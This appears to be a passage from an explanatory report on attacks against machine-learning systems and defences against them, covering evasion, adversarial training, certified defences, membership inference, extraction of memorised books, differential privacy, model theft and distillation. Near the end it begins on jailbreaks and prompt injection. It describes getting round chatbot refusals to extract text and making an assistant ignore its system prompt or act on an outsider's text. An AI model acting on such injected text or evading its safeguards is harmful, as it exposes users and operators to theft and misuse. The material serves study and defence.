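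Work on intrusion detectors, which look for attacks in network traffic, supports the same conclusion. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's group could not identify any attacker who computed gradients in practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) says the same of attacks on intrusion detectors and adds that outsiders normally cannot query such a detector or see its gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real cases, most of them from MITRE ATLAS. In some, academics had attacked a production system without malice, and it was unclear who would want to do the same for gain.

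Investigators usually see the altered file but not how somebody made it, so they can't rule out that criminals sometimes use gradients. But criminals have little reason to use them while cropping a picture works. Most research on defences concentrates on changes smaller than ε, but cropping or blurring can change thousands of pixels by far more than that. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) had already questioned how the standard threat model applied to real deployments.

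### Training on attacks

Adversarial training, the most studied defence, puts the attacker's problem inside the developer's:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

For each batch of training examples, the developer first runs an attack such as projected gradient descent against the current model to approximate the inner maximum. The developer then takes an ordinary training step on the altered examples, with their correct labels. This trains the model to respond correctly to the worst nearby version of each example that the attack could find.

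In the linear classifier, the worst attack always lowers a fraud's score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, so training against it pushes that sum down. If the sum fell from 100 to 40 while the payment's score stayed at 3, the thief could lower the score only to 1.4. The fraud probability would then be just above the bank's threshold of 0.8, and the bank would still block the payment.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that using the usual ten-step attack in training makes each training step take nine times as much computation. A single-step attack takes less, but a model trained this way can suddenly lose its resistance to stronger attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), half the runs of one fast method failed this way. With a safeguard added, four out of four runs avoided this failure,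 with an average accuracy of 50.45% under attack.

### Defences that come with a guarantee

Adversarial training gives no assurance against an attack that nobody has tried. Randomized smoothing does, within limits. The defender adds random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the input many times, runs the classifier on each noisy copy, and takes the most common answer. Let pA be the probability of the most common answer and pB that of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change with an L2 norm below

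R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the bell curve.

The proof works by finding the worst possible classifier for a given pA, which has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's movement. Moving the input a distance r towards this boundary lowers pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ) and can raise pB to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The leading answer stays ahead until these two values are equal, and solving for r gives the formula.

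With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64. In a small colour image of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, an attacker could reach this distance by changing every number by 0.0116. That is about 3 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so the guarantee would not cover a change of 8 steps to every number.

More noise increases σ but also makes the picture harder to classify, which lowers pA. The defender has to estimate the probabilities from a sample, so every answer requires many runs of the model. The guarantee holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and some inputs get no certificate.

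Formal verification instead tries to prove that no allowed change alters the answer. A simple method tracks the range of values that each part of the network could take. For the bank's linear classifier with ε = 0.01, the score of 3 must stay between 2 and 4. The fraud probability is then at least 0.88, which proves that the bank will block every allowed version of the payment.

In a deep network, these ranges become too wide because the method doesn't track how values depend on one another. If a lies between 0 and 1, a crude calculation puts a − a between −1 and 1, although the answer is always 0. The verifier may then fail to prove that a safe input is safe. Exact methods avoid this by considering whether each unit is on or off, but 100 units allow about 10^30 combinations. Solvers such as Reluplex can rule out many of these without checking them one by one, but Vassilev and colleagues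 say that verification is still limited by poor scalability, the computation required and the narrow set of operations these methods support.

### How robust the best models are

Researchers compare defences by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. An early copy of the site, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, lists results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. One ordinary network on the list classified 94.78% of the untouched images correctly and 0.00% under attack.

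Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed 186 robust models from the leaderboard. The table shows the most robust model for each test.

| Test | Largest change allowed | Accuracy on untouched images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per colour value | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 norm of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 per colour value | 75.13% | 44.78% |
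| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 4/255 per colour value | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist. Scores have improved slowly. On the first of these tests, a well-known model from 2018 scored 44.04%, and the best score in October 2020 was 65.87%.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a stronger attack might succeed where AutoAttack failed. New attacks still find weaknesses. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) tests an attack that changes only a few pixels but can change them by a large amount. Across its CIFAR-10 tests, the new attack succeeded on 455 images where the standard attack failed, and the standard attack succeeded on 263 where the new one failed. Running only one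 of them would have overestimated the models' robustness.

Bartoldson and colleagues asked whether more computing power would solve the problem. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data, fitted curves to the results, and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Their best model, which scored 74%, used a little over 10^21. The exact figure deserves little weight, because the prediction extends the curves to about a billion times more computation and assumes that methods stay the same. Still, the prediction suggests that developers will need better methods as well as more chips.

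They also found that a perfect score on the test would require a model to give answers that people would consider wrong. In a small study, people classified only about 90% of the attacked images correctly, because some no longer looked like their original label. One picture labelled "horse" had changed enough that people disagreed with the label.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation for the fragility. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a network classified it as, for example, a cat with at least 90% confidence. From many such images, they estimated in how many independent directions an image could vary and still be classified as a cat. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network had about 3,060 such directions out of a possible 3,072, compared with roughly 20 for real photographs of one class. If the images a network classifies as cats extend in almost every direction,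 every picture of a dog has one of them close by. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions were more robust. This correlation does not show that reducing the number would make a network more robust.

### Why defences keep failing

Many defences have worked only by making the gradient useless, which researchers call gradient masking. Suppose the bank rounds every feature to the nearest 0.1 before scoring a payment. A tiny change to a feature then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero, projected gradient descent makes no progress, and the defence looks perfect.

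But the thief can compute the gradient as if there were no rounding and then test the result on the real system. When he moves each feature by 0.04, about 40% of them cross a rounding boundary and move by a full 0.1, so the score still falls by about 4, as it did before. Athalye and colleagues defeated several published defences with a more general version of this method. When computing the gradient, they replaced the step that had no useful gradient with a smooth approximation.

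Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods of detecting adversarial examples by using adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Tramèr and colleagues later broke 13 more defences. Some defences fail even against standard attacks such as AutoAttack, which reduced the accuracy of one defence on the 2020 leaderboard, from a leading 2019 computer vision conference, to 0.28%.

Some signs of gradient masking are easy to check. According to *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021), attacks that use gradients should do better than attacks that don't, and more steps should make an attack more successful. If random guessing works better than following the gradient, the gradient is probably masked. A defence can pass these checks and still look more robust than it is, because of a subtler effect described in *Imbalanced Gradients*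 (2020). Gradient masking can also inflate robustness estimates made without running an attack, as *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) showed for one such method.

Good adaptive attacks take time and cannot be standardised, so RobustBench relies on a fixed set of attacks and restricts the kinds of model it accepts. The current record holders all use the defence from *MeanSparse* (2024), which Amini and colleagues tested with an adaptive attack they designed themselves. On a small network, this attack lowered accuracy further than an ordinary attack did, but the defence still gave a significant gain over the undefended version, so most of the evidence favoured it. Researchers who test their own defence have an incentive to stop once it survives, so an independent attack would be more convincing. The same is true of defences for language models.

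Tramèr showed that detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly, even though a detector lets the bank refuse a suspicious payment. Suppose a detector accepts and correctly labels every unaltered input, and either rejects or correctly labels any input altered by up to ε. Given an input altered by at most ε/2, a search of all points within ε/2 of it will find one that the detector accepts, because the original input is such a point. Any accepted point in that range lies within ε of the original, so its label must be right. Returning that label gives a classifier that withstands changes up to ε/2.

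The search might take far too long, so a practical detector does not guarantee a practical classifier. The argument is still a reason to doubt claims of near-perfect detection when nobody has built a classifier that is nearly as good.

### The price in accuracy

Robust models usually do worse on ordinary inputs. Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same design, or of a related design in about half of the comparisons, where no figure existed for the exact one. The average loss in accuracy was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 with the 8/255 limit, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) still describes a modest drop in clean accuracy as a common trade-off.

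Researchers disagree about whether the trade-off is inherent. Vassilev and colleagues call it inherent, and Bunzel cites a theoretical analysis by Tsipras and colleagues that reached the same conclusion. An invented dataset shows how the trade-off can arise. Each example belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature equals the class 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The other 10,000 features are weak, each equal to 0.03 times the class plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1.

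A single weak feature barely helps predict the class, but the average of all 10,000 has noise of 0.01, so its sign gives the right class 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 can move the average from 0.03 to −0.03, which reduces accuracy to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. No training method can achieve both 99.9% accuracy and robustness on this dataset, because that accuracy depends on the features that the attacker can reverse.

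Real images may not resemble this dataset. People classify ordinary photographs accurately and are hard to fool with small changes, so accuracy and robustness can coexist, at least in human vision. Pang and colleagues argued that a better definition of robustness could reconcile the two. The mislabelled horse supports this, because a model that answers according to what the picture shows is marked wrong. Bunzel found two robust models that each beat their ordinary counterparts by 0.4 points, though differences that small could come from the choice of comparison. The trade-off is proven for some data and common in current models, but nobody has shown that it must hold for natural images.

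A buyer has to decide whether the robustness of current models is worth their lower accuracy on untouched images. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 model scores 99.5% on such images. Assuming the ordinary model scores zero under attack, the most robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only if more than about 7% of inputs are adversarial. Few services face a rate close to that. But this comparison counts every mistake equally, and at a bank one successful theft may cost far more than several wrongly declined cards.

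### Proofs in cryptography and in machine learning

Vassilev and colleagues attribute part of the difficulty to the lack of theoretically secure algorithms for many machine learning tasks. They cite cryptography as a field where formal methods give real assurance but require substantial resources. Machine learning does have some proofs, however, and not everything in cryptography is proven.

Some cryptography is secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The classic example is the one-time pad, which combines each message with a new random key of the same length, but it is too inconvenient for most purposes. The public-key systems that protect web traffic depend on certain problems, such as factoring very large numbers, being too hard to solve in practice. Their security proofs show only that breaking the system would be as hard as solving the problem. Nobody has proved that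 these problems are too hard, and a large enough quantum computer would solve some of them. For common ciphers such as AES, confidence comes mainly from decades of failed attacks.

Some proofs in machine learning hold however much computing power the attacker has. Randomized smoothing provides one such guarantee, but it is weak because it covers only small changes to one input and does not ensure that the original answer was right.

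The two fields differ more in what they can define and design. Cryptographers can say precisely what an attacker must not learn, and they design the system so that anyone without the key faces a hard problem. A developer of an image classifier has no formula for "still looks like a stop sign", and the perturbation limit ε is a poor substitute. The developer also has to learn the classifier from examples and cannot choose it for its security. A guess at a 128-bit key succeeds about once in 10^38 tries, while AutoAttack fools the best CIFAR-10 model on about one image in four. NIST's contrast fairly describes how much assurance the two fields provide, but it is wrong if it means that deployed cryptography rests on unconditional proof.

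### Impossibility results

Several theorems suggest that perfect defences cannot exist. Vassilev and colleagues cite one showing that if a language model has any probability of some unwanted behaviour, there are prompts that will trigger it. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it therefore leaves the model open to such prompts. Another theorem shows that a model cannot detect every impermissible output. Fang and colleagues proved limits on detecting inputs unlike the training data when their distribution overlaps with that of the training data.

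Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, goes further and argues that no set of guardrails on an AI system can be complete. He adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that no fixed set of rules can prove every truth of mathematics. His proof considers a checker that accepts only valid proofs, and goes roughly as follows:

1. Take a prompt x that the policy forbids, and the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n".
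2. There are finitely many programs of length n or less, and infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true for some x.
3. Write a program that searches all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and prints the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement. Only the number n in this program grows, and it takes about log₂ n bits, so for large n the program is shorter than n.
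4. If the program ever printed an x, it would be a short program that outputs x, which contradicts the statement. The checker therefore never accepts a proof, although the statement is true for infinitely many prompts.

The argument is sound as a result about program lengths, but it doesn't support Vassilev's conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. The checker fails to prove how long a program must be to produce x, but a guardrail only has to decide whether to block x. The proof even takes x from the prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". A guardrail that refused everything would be useless, but it would miss no harmful prompt. A theorem about real guardrails would therefore have to account for the balance between refusing too much and too little.

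A second version of the theorem, for systems with a limit on prompt length, has a further gap. In one of its two cases the statement about x is false, so a checker misses no true statement by failing to confirm it. The paper seems to have drawn no published reply. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, had found a similar weakness elsewhere. They concluded that such theorems rule out 100% guarantees of security, but that some don't apply widely because they are too specific or rest on hidden assumptions.

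Even a valid impossibility theorem may matter little in practice, because a prompt or an altered payment can exist without anyone being able to find it with reasonable effort. Vassilev notes that his proof gives attackers no method for finding such prompts, and he advises defenders to keep searching for new adversarial prompts and update their rules. Vassilev and colleagues support testing before deployment because it can make an attack require more effort than most attackers will put in, but they recommend other measures alongside it. The bank could limit daily transfers, delay the first payment to a new recipient, and have an analyst review uncertain cases. All three would limit a thief's gains even after he had found a payment that the classifier gets wrong.

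## Attacks on privacy and theft of models

An attacker can benefit from a model without causing it to make mistakes. The fraud classifier's correct answers depend on the payments it was trained on, so they can reveal something about those payments. With enough answers, a competitor can also copy the classifier. NIST classifies both as privacy attacks, although the first reveals information about the training data and the second reveals information about the model itself.

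| Attack | What the attacker learns | Example at the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a given record was in the training data | Whether a neighbour's payment was among the training records |
| Data reconstruction | The contents of a record | The amount and place of that payment |
| Property inference | A fact about the training data as a whole | The share of the bank's payments that were fraudulent |
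| Training-data extraction | Text that a generative model memorised | A paragraph from a customer's letter |
| Model extraction | The model's weights, architecture or function | The classifier's weights |

Data reconstruction doesn't require machine learning. Suppose a bank publishes the total balance at a branch on Monday and again on Tuesday. If one customer closed an account in between and nothing else changed, the difference is that customer's balance.

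Reconstructing training data from a classifier is harder. Model inversion produces something typical of a class, such as a face resembling those in the training set, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that it can't directly recover the training records. Of the stronger attacks, one requires the attacker to know every training record except the one being reconstructed, and another requires the model's weights.

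An assistant can also leak documents it reads while in use, but attackers usually get these through prompt injection.

### Testing for membership

Training lowers a model's loss on the records it uses, so those records tend to have a lower loss than similar ones it wasn't trained on. Yeom and colleagues proposed a simple test based on this, in which the attacker calls a record a member of the training set if its loss is below a threshold, such as the average loss on the training data. Suppose that average is 0.10 and the classifier gives a legitimate payment a fraud probability of 0.05. The payment's loss is about 0.05, so the attacker calls it a member.

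The weakness of this test is that some records are easy. A weekly supermarket payment has a low loss whether or not the bank trained on it. The likelihood-ratio attack, or LiRA, allows for this by working out what is normal for each record:

1. The attacker gathers similar data and trains many models on it, some with the record in question and some without.
2. The attacker notes the score that each model gives the record's correct label, and fits one bell curve to the scores from models trained with the record and another to the rest.
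3. The attacker queries the real model and calculates how much more likely its score is under the "with" curve than under the "without" curve.

Let the score be ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. Suppose the curves for an unusual payment centre on 4 with the record and 2 without it, each with a standard deviation of 1. If the real model scores 4.5, the ratio is e^3, or about 20, which is good evidence of membership. For the supermarket payment, both curves might centre on 5. A score of 5 then gives a ratio of 1, which is no evidence either way, although the payment's loss of 0.007 would easily have passed the simpler test.

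### Why false positives matter most

Suppose an attacker has a list of 100,000 people, of whom 1,000 were in a study of a rare disease. One attack identifies 50% of the members and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. It flags 500 members and 9,900 other people, so about 5% of the people it flags were in the study. A second attack identifies only 5% of the members but wrongly flags 0.01% of everyone else. It flags 50 members and about 10 other people, so about 83% of the people it flags were in the study.

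Average accuracy ranks these two attacks in the wrong order. When members and non-members count equally, the first attack is right 70% of the time and the second 52.5%, barely better than guessing. But an insurer could trust only the second attack enough to act on a name it flagged. Researchers therefore report the true-positive rate (the share of members an attack finds) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members it wrongly flags).

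The proportion of members on the list matters too. If half the people on it had been in the study, the first attack would also have been right 83% of the time. Experiments often use such an even split, which makes the attack look better than it is. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) tested LiRA with smaller shares of members and with thresholds set using only the attacker's own models. Its precision, the share of accusations that are right, fell substantially from near-perfect on models that generalised well. Standard methods of preventing overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely, weakened the attack without making the model less useful. LiRA still ranked records usefully by risk, so it remains a good tool for developers checking their own models.

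### Membership in a language model's data

Running LiRA against language models takes a lot of computation because the attacker has to train many of them. Earlier researchers mostly used tests that need less computation, and some reported an AUC (also called AUROC, the measure used for backdoor probes) of about 0.8, where guessing scores 0.5. Many of those studies used text published after the model was trained as the non-members, so a test could score well by detecting newer subjects or wording instead of membership.

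Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran the compute-intensive version of membership inference. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random halves of collections of web text, so members and non-members came from the same source. The main attacks used 128 reference models each, because doubling that number improved the AUC by only 0.2%.

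When the researchers trained models in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of text suited to the model's size, the attack's highest AUC was 0.699, against a model with 85 million parameters. Against the largest model, it was 0.553. Repeating the training text made the attack more effective. The AUC was 0.620 against a 44-million-parameter model trained once on all its text, and 0.744 against one trained twice on half as much text.

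These models are tiny by current standards, so the results may not carry over to the largest systems. But they suggest that an outsider who can't train 128 reference models will struggle to prove that one document was in a model's pre-training data. The risk is greater for a bank that fine-tunes its assistant on several passes over a few thousand customer letters.

### Extracting text word for word

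Extraction gives the attacker the text itself. The usual test is to give a model 50 tokens of a document and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. A match also means the text was almost certainly in the training data, because a long exact match is very unlikely by chance. A failed extraction is much weaker evidence that the text was absent. Hayes's group found no correlation between how easily a text could be extracted and how well LiRA identified it as part of the training data.

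Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, used the first 500 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to reconstruct the book with very high similarity from a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. Among other books, reconstruction worked better for the more popular ones, which probably appear many times in the training data. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) covered 200 books and 14 models, and also found that memorisation varied widely from book to book.

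The models in those experiments had published weights. Commercial chatbots add refusals and filters. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether these prevent extraction. In August and September 2025 they gave four commercial models the opening words of a book and then repeatedly asked for more. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. The table gives their best result for the first Harry Potter book.

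| Model | Share of the book recovered | Did the researchers have to bypass a refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed between models, so the results aren't a fair ranking. The researchers also chose mostly books that Llama was known to have memorised, and most of their experiments recovered 10% of a book or less. Still, refusals and filters did not remove memorised text from the models. When the researchers' 90-day notice to the companies ended in December 2025, the method still worked on some systems.

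A customer's letter, unlike a bestseller, may appear only once in the training data, but models can still reveal personal details. Vassilev and colleagues cite work in which some models revealed email addresses at rates above 8%, though they sometimes attached an address to the wrong person. Attackers who know more about a text can extract more of it. Removing duplicates and personal details before training reduces the risk and is easier than removing data from a trained model.

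### A limit on what anyone can learn

Differential privacy limits how much one record can affect a result. Let M be a randomised procedure, such as a training algorithm that adds noise, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in that D contains one extra record. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S],

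and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. A smaller ε means that the output depends less on any one record.

For example, the bank could protect privacy when publishing its number of fraud victims by adding noise to the count from a Laplace distribution, whose probability falls by a factor of e^ε for each step of 1 away from the centre. Adding or removing one victim shifts the true count by 1, so the probability of publishing any given number changes by at most a factor of e^ε.

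The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be the set of outputs that lead an attacker to say "member". If the record was in the data, the attacker says this with probability Pr[M(D) ∈ S], the true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], the false-positive rate. Therefore

true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate.

With ε = 1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the attacker can identify at most 2.7% of members (e × 1%). This limit holds for any attack, including future ones, even if the attacker knows every other record.

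The Census Bureau used ε = 19.61 for the published results of the 2020 US census, a value so large that the guarantee excludes nothing in practice. Since e^ε is about 330 million, at a false-positive rate of 1% the formula limits the true-positive rate to about 3.3 million, but no rate can exceed 1 anyway. The bound restricts the attacker only at false-positive rates below one in 330 million. Exchanging D and D′ gives a second limit, but at a false-positive rate of 1% it rules out only attacks that find more than 99.9999997% of members.

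The bound describes the worst case, and real attempts to identify members of the census data may fall far short of it. The bureau adopted differential privacy after its own study of reconstruction attacks on census data, and noise can make those attacks harder even when the formal guarantee is weak. But knowing that a dataset is "differentially private" is of little use without knowing ε, which determines how strong the guarantee is.

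Developers usually train differentially private models with an algorithm called DP-SGD. For each batch, it caps the change that any one training example can make to the weights, adds up the changes, and adds random noise. More noise gives a smaller ε, which means stronger privacy, but a less accurate model. The standard calculation of ε often overstates the privacy loss, so developers who insist on a small value may give up accuracy unnecessarily. Many choose a large ε instead.

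### Auditing by attack

If the proven ε is too large to be informative, developers can attack their own model to estimate how much it really leaks. They insert canaries, invented records that are easy to recognise, into the training data at random and then test which ones an attack can identify as members. Rearranging the bound gives

ε ≥ ln(true-positive rate / false-positive rate).

If the attack finds 20% of the inserted canaries and wrongly flags 1% of those left out, ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3, allowing for sampling error. If the developer had claimed ε = 1, the proof or the code would have to contain a mistake.

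An audit can reveal that a system leaks but can't rule out leaks, because a better attack might succeed. The proof gives an upper limit on ε, and the audit gives a lower one. If these limits are 19.61 and 3, the true value could be anywhere between them. Vassilev and colleagues recommend using both a proof and an audit. Newer methods reduce the computation an audit needs by testing many canaries in a single training run.

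Differential privacy also has limits that no choice of ε removes. It hides the effect of one payment, but the share of fraudulent payments depends on all of them, and several studies found that it failed to stop property inference. It does not stop model extraction either, because the classifier still has to give useful answers, and a competitor can learn from them. A copy made only from a differentially private model's answers keeps the same guarantee for the original training records, so the theft would not weaken the customers' protection.

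### Recovering weights through queries

Attackers can steal a model by working out its parameters from its answers, training another model to imitate those answers, or breaking in and taking the file. NIST's taxonomy covers some of these methods more thoroughly than others.

| Route | What the thief gets | Covered by NIST's taxonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Recovering parameters through queries | Some or all of the weights | Yes, as model extraction |
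| Distillation | A different model with similar behaviour | Partly |
| Intrusion | The exact weights | No |

For a simple model, the first route needs only arithmetic. If the bank's server returns the fraud probability p, then ln(p/(1 − p)) recovers the score. A payment with one feature set to 1 and the rest to 0 has a score equal to that feature's weight. If the server accepts such inputs, 1,000 queries reveal all 1,000 weights. Tramèr's group demonstrated similar attacks on several commercial machine learning services.

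Neural networks are much harder to recover. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, changes the weights but not the outputs, so no set of queries can show which arrangement the owner has. An attacker can at best recover a model that gives the same outputs, and Jagielski and colleagues showed that even this is computationally prohibitive in general.

Attackers can still recover part of a model. The last step of a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. However many prompts an attacker sends, the lists of scores can vary in only h independent directions, so counting those directions reveals h. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack that recovered h and the final matrix from commercial language models, apart from transformations that no query could detect. The matrix is only one of a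 model's many layers. Services can make such attacks harder by returning less detail about token probabilities.

Researchers have also extracted neural networks from the electromagnetic signals that hardware gives off. The taxonomy classifies this as model extraction, although the report describes model extraction as an attack made by submitting queries.

### Training on a model's answers

Distillation does not require access to a model's weights. The developer sends a strong model many prompts, collects its answers, and trains a weaker model to predict those answers token by token. The strong model can also grade the weaker model's work, replacing the reward model in the InstructGPT pipeline. Companies routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but distilling another company's model is disputed.

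In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax allegedly generated more than 13 million of these and DeepSeek about 150,000. Anthropic said the companies concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning, and that MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

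These accounts averaged fewer than 700 exchanges each, which an ordinary customer could easily reach, so a limit on queries per account would have caught little. Anthropic says it looked for repetitive prompts aimed at the same skill across many accounts, and traced the companies through network addresses, payment patterns and request metadata. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts and mixed these prompts with unrelated customers' requests.

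OpenAI made similar accusations in a letter to Congress dated 12 February, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. On 8 September the NSA (the US signals intelligence agency), the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming six Chinese companies. The agencies alleged that the companies had taken billions of tokens from American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Later that month OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

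The totals vary widely depending on who counts and when. Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June (Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*). By September, it was reporting more than 151 million exchanges for May to July, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Since both periods include May and June, either traffic was far higher in July or Anthropic had linked more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba.

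### What the parties dispute

China's foreign ministry told the US to stop making "unfounded accusations" (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). The commerce ministry replied that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation, and that the US claims had no legal basis (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026). Computer Weekly adds that the American companies are themselves widely accused of training on other people's work without permission.

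Anthropic and the US agencies both accept that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to the use of false accounts, breaches of terms of service and evasion of restrictions. A company that trained its own models on other people's work has a weaker moral case, but that doesn't determine whether the alleged conduct happened.

The evidence is hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic's February post describes the metadata but does not publish it. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports export controls against China. Its account is specific enough to be credible, and the agencies' advisory supports it, though the agencies may have relied partly on data from the companies making the accusations. The claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on distillation has less support. Counts of exchanges don't measure how much a model improved, and nobody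 has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without the exchanges.

Developers are now trying to make their models' answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic said in October that, in early results, its safeguards cut the data distillers could obtain by 90% to 99%, according to EconoTimes. That figure covers data taken through Anthropic's own platform, but distillers can also buy records of other people's conversations. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes this route as harder to stop.

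Terminology is a smaller problem. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) uses "model extraction" as another name for distillation, but NIST's glossary defines the term more narrowly. A supplier who promises the bank protection against "model extraction" should say which definition it is using.

### Protecting the file of weights

A thief who copies a model's weights has the exact model and can query it without limit, and the developer has no account to ban. The thief can also run white-box attacks on the model and fine-tune it to remove its refusals. NIST's index has no entry for this theft, which is a conventional break-in.

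The most widely used framework comes from RAND, an American research organisation. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues identified 38 ways to steal weights, estimated which kinds of attacker could use each, and defined five security levels. Level 1 is meant to withstand amateurs, level 3 organised cybercriminals and insiders, and level 5 the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. Each level comes with a preliminary set of safeguards that should roughly achieve it.

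The size of large models makes their weights somewhat harder to steal. A trillion weights stored in one byte each fill a terabyte, and if a data centre limited outgoing traffic to a megabyte per second, copying them would take more than 11 days, giving staff time to notice. This only works if the weights stay in the data centre, and in *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, the speaker said that some were still on researchers' laptops. The bank's classifier lacks this protection because its 1,000 weights fit in a short email.

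Level 5 is still a goal. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first revision of a standard for it, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, in May. The version updated in June sets out 43 controls adapted from NIST's general catalogue and aims for level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The standard starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these take years to arrange. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo calls for a national programme to get there and warns that AI will make weaker attackers more capable. If he is right, safeguards that meet level 3 today may not stop the same criminals in a few years.

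Protecting the weights also doesn't protect the knowledge of how to make them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to training methods and design know-how, listing 44 ways of stealing them and defining five security levels of its own. A cap on outgoing traffic does little to prevent this kind of theft, since an employee can pass on some of these ideas in a brief conversation.

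## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and hijacked agents

The bank's assistant can already read the bank's letters and emails, so an outsider who wants them only needs to get the assistant to act on text he wrote. He doesn't have to steal a model or break into a server. Attacks of this kind happen while a language model is in use. They differ in who writes the text, how it reaches the model and who is harmed.

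| Attack | Who writes the text | How it reaches the model | Who usually suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting attack | The system's user | In the user's own messages | Depends on the aim |
| Jailbreak | The system's user | In messages that get round restrictions on output | The public, if the answer helps someone do harm |
| Direct prompt injection | The system's user | In messages that software adds to the owner's instructions | The application's owner |
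| Indirect prompt injection | An outsider | In an email, web page, file or tool result | The user |

Jailbreaks and direct prompt injections are both direct prompting attacks. A customer who gets a bank's assistant to ignore its system prompt and explain how to launder money has done both. The bank can close that customer's account, but this doesn't work against an indirect injection, because the account involved belongs to the victim. When an indirect injection makes an agent carry out the attacker's task, researchers call it agent hijacking.

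### Instructions and data in one stream

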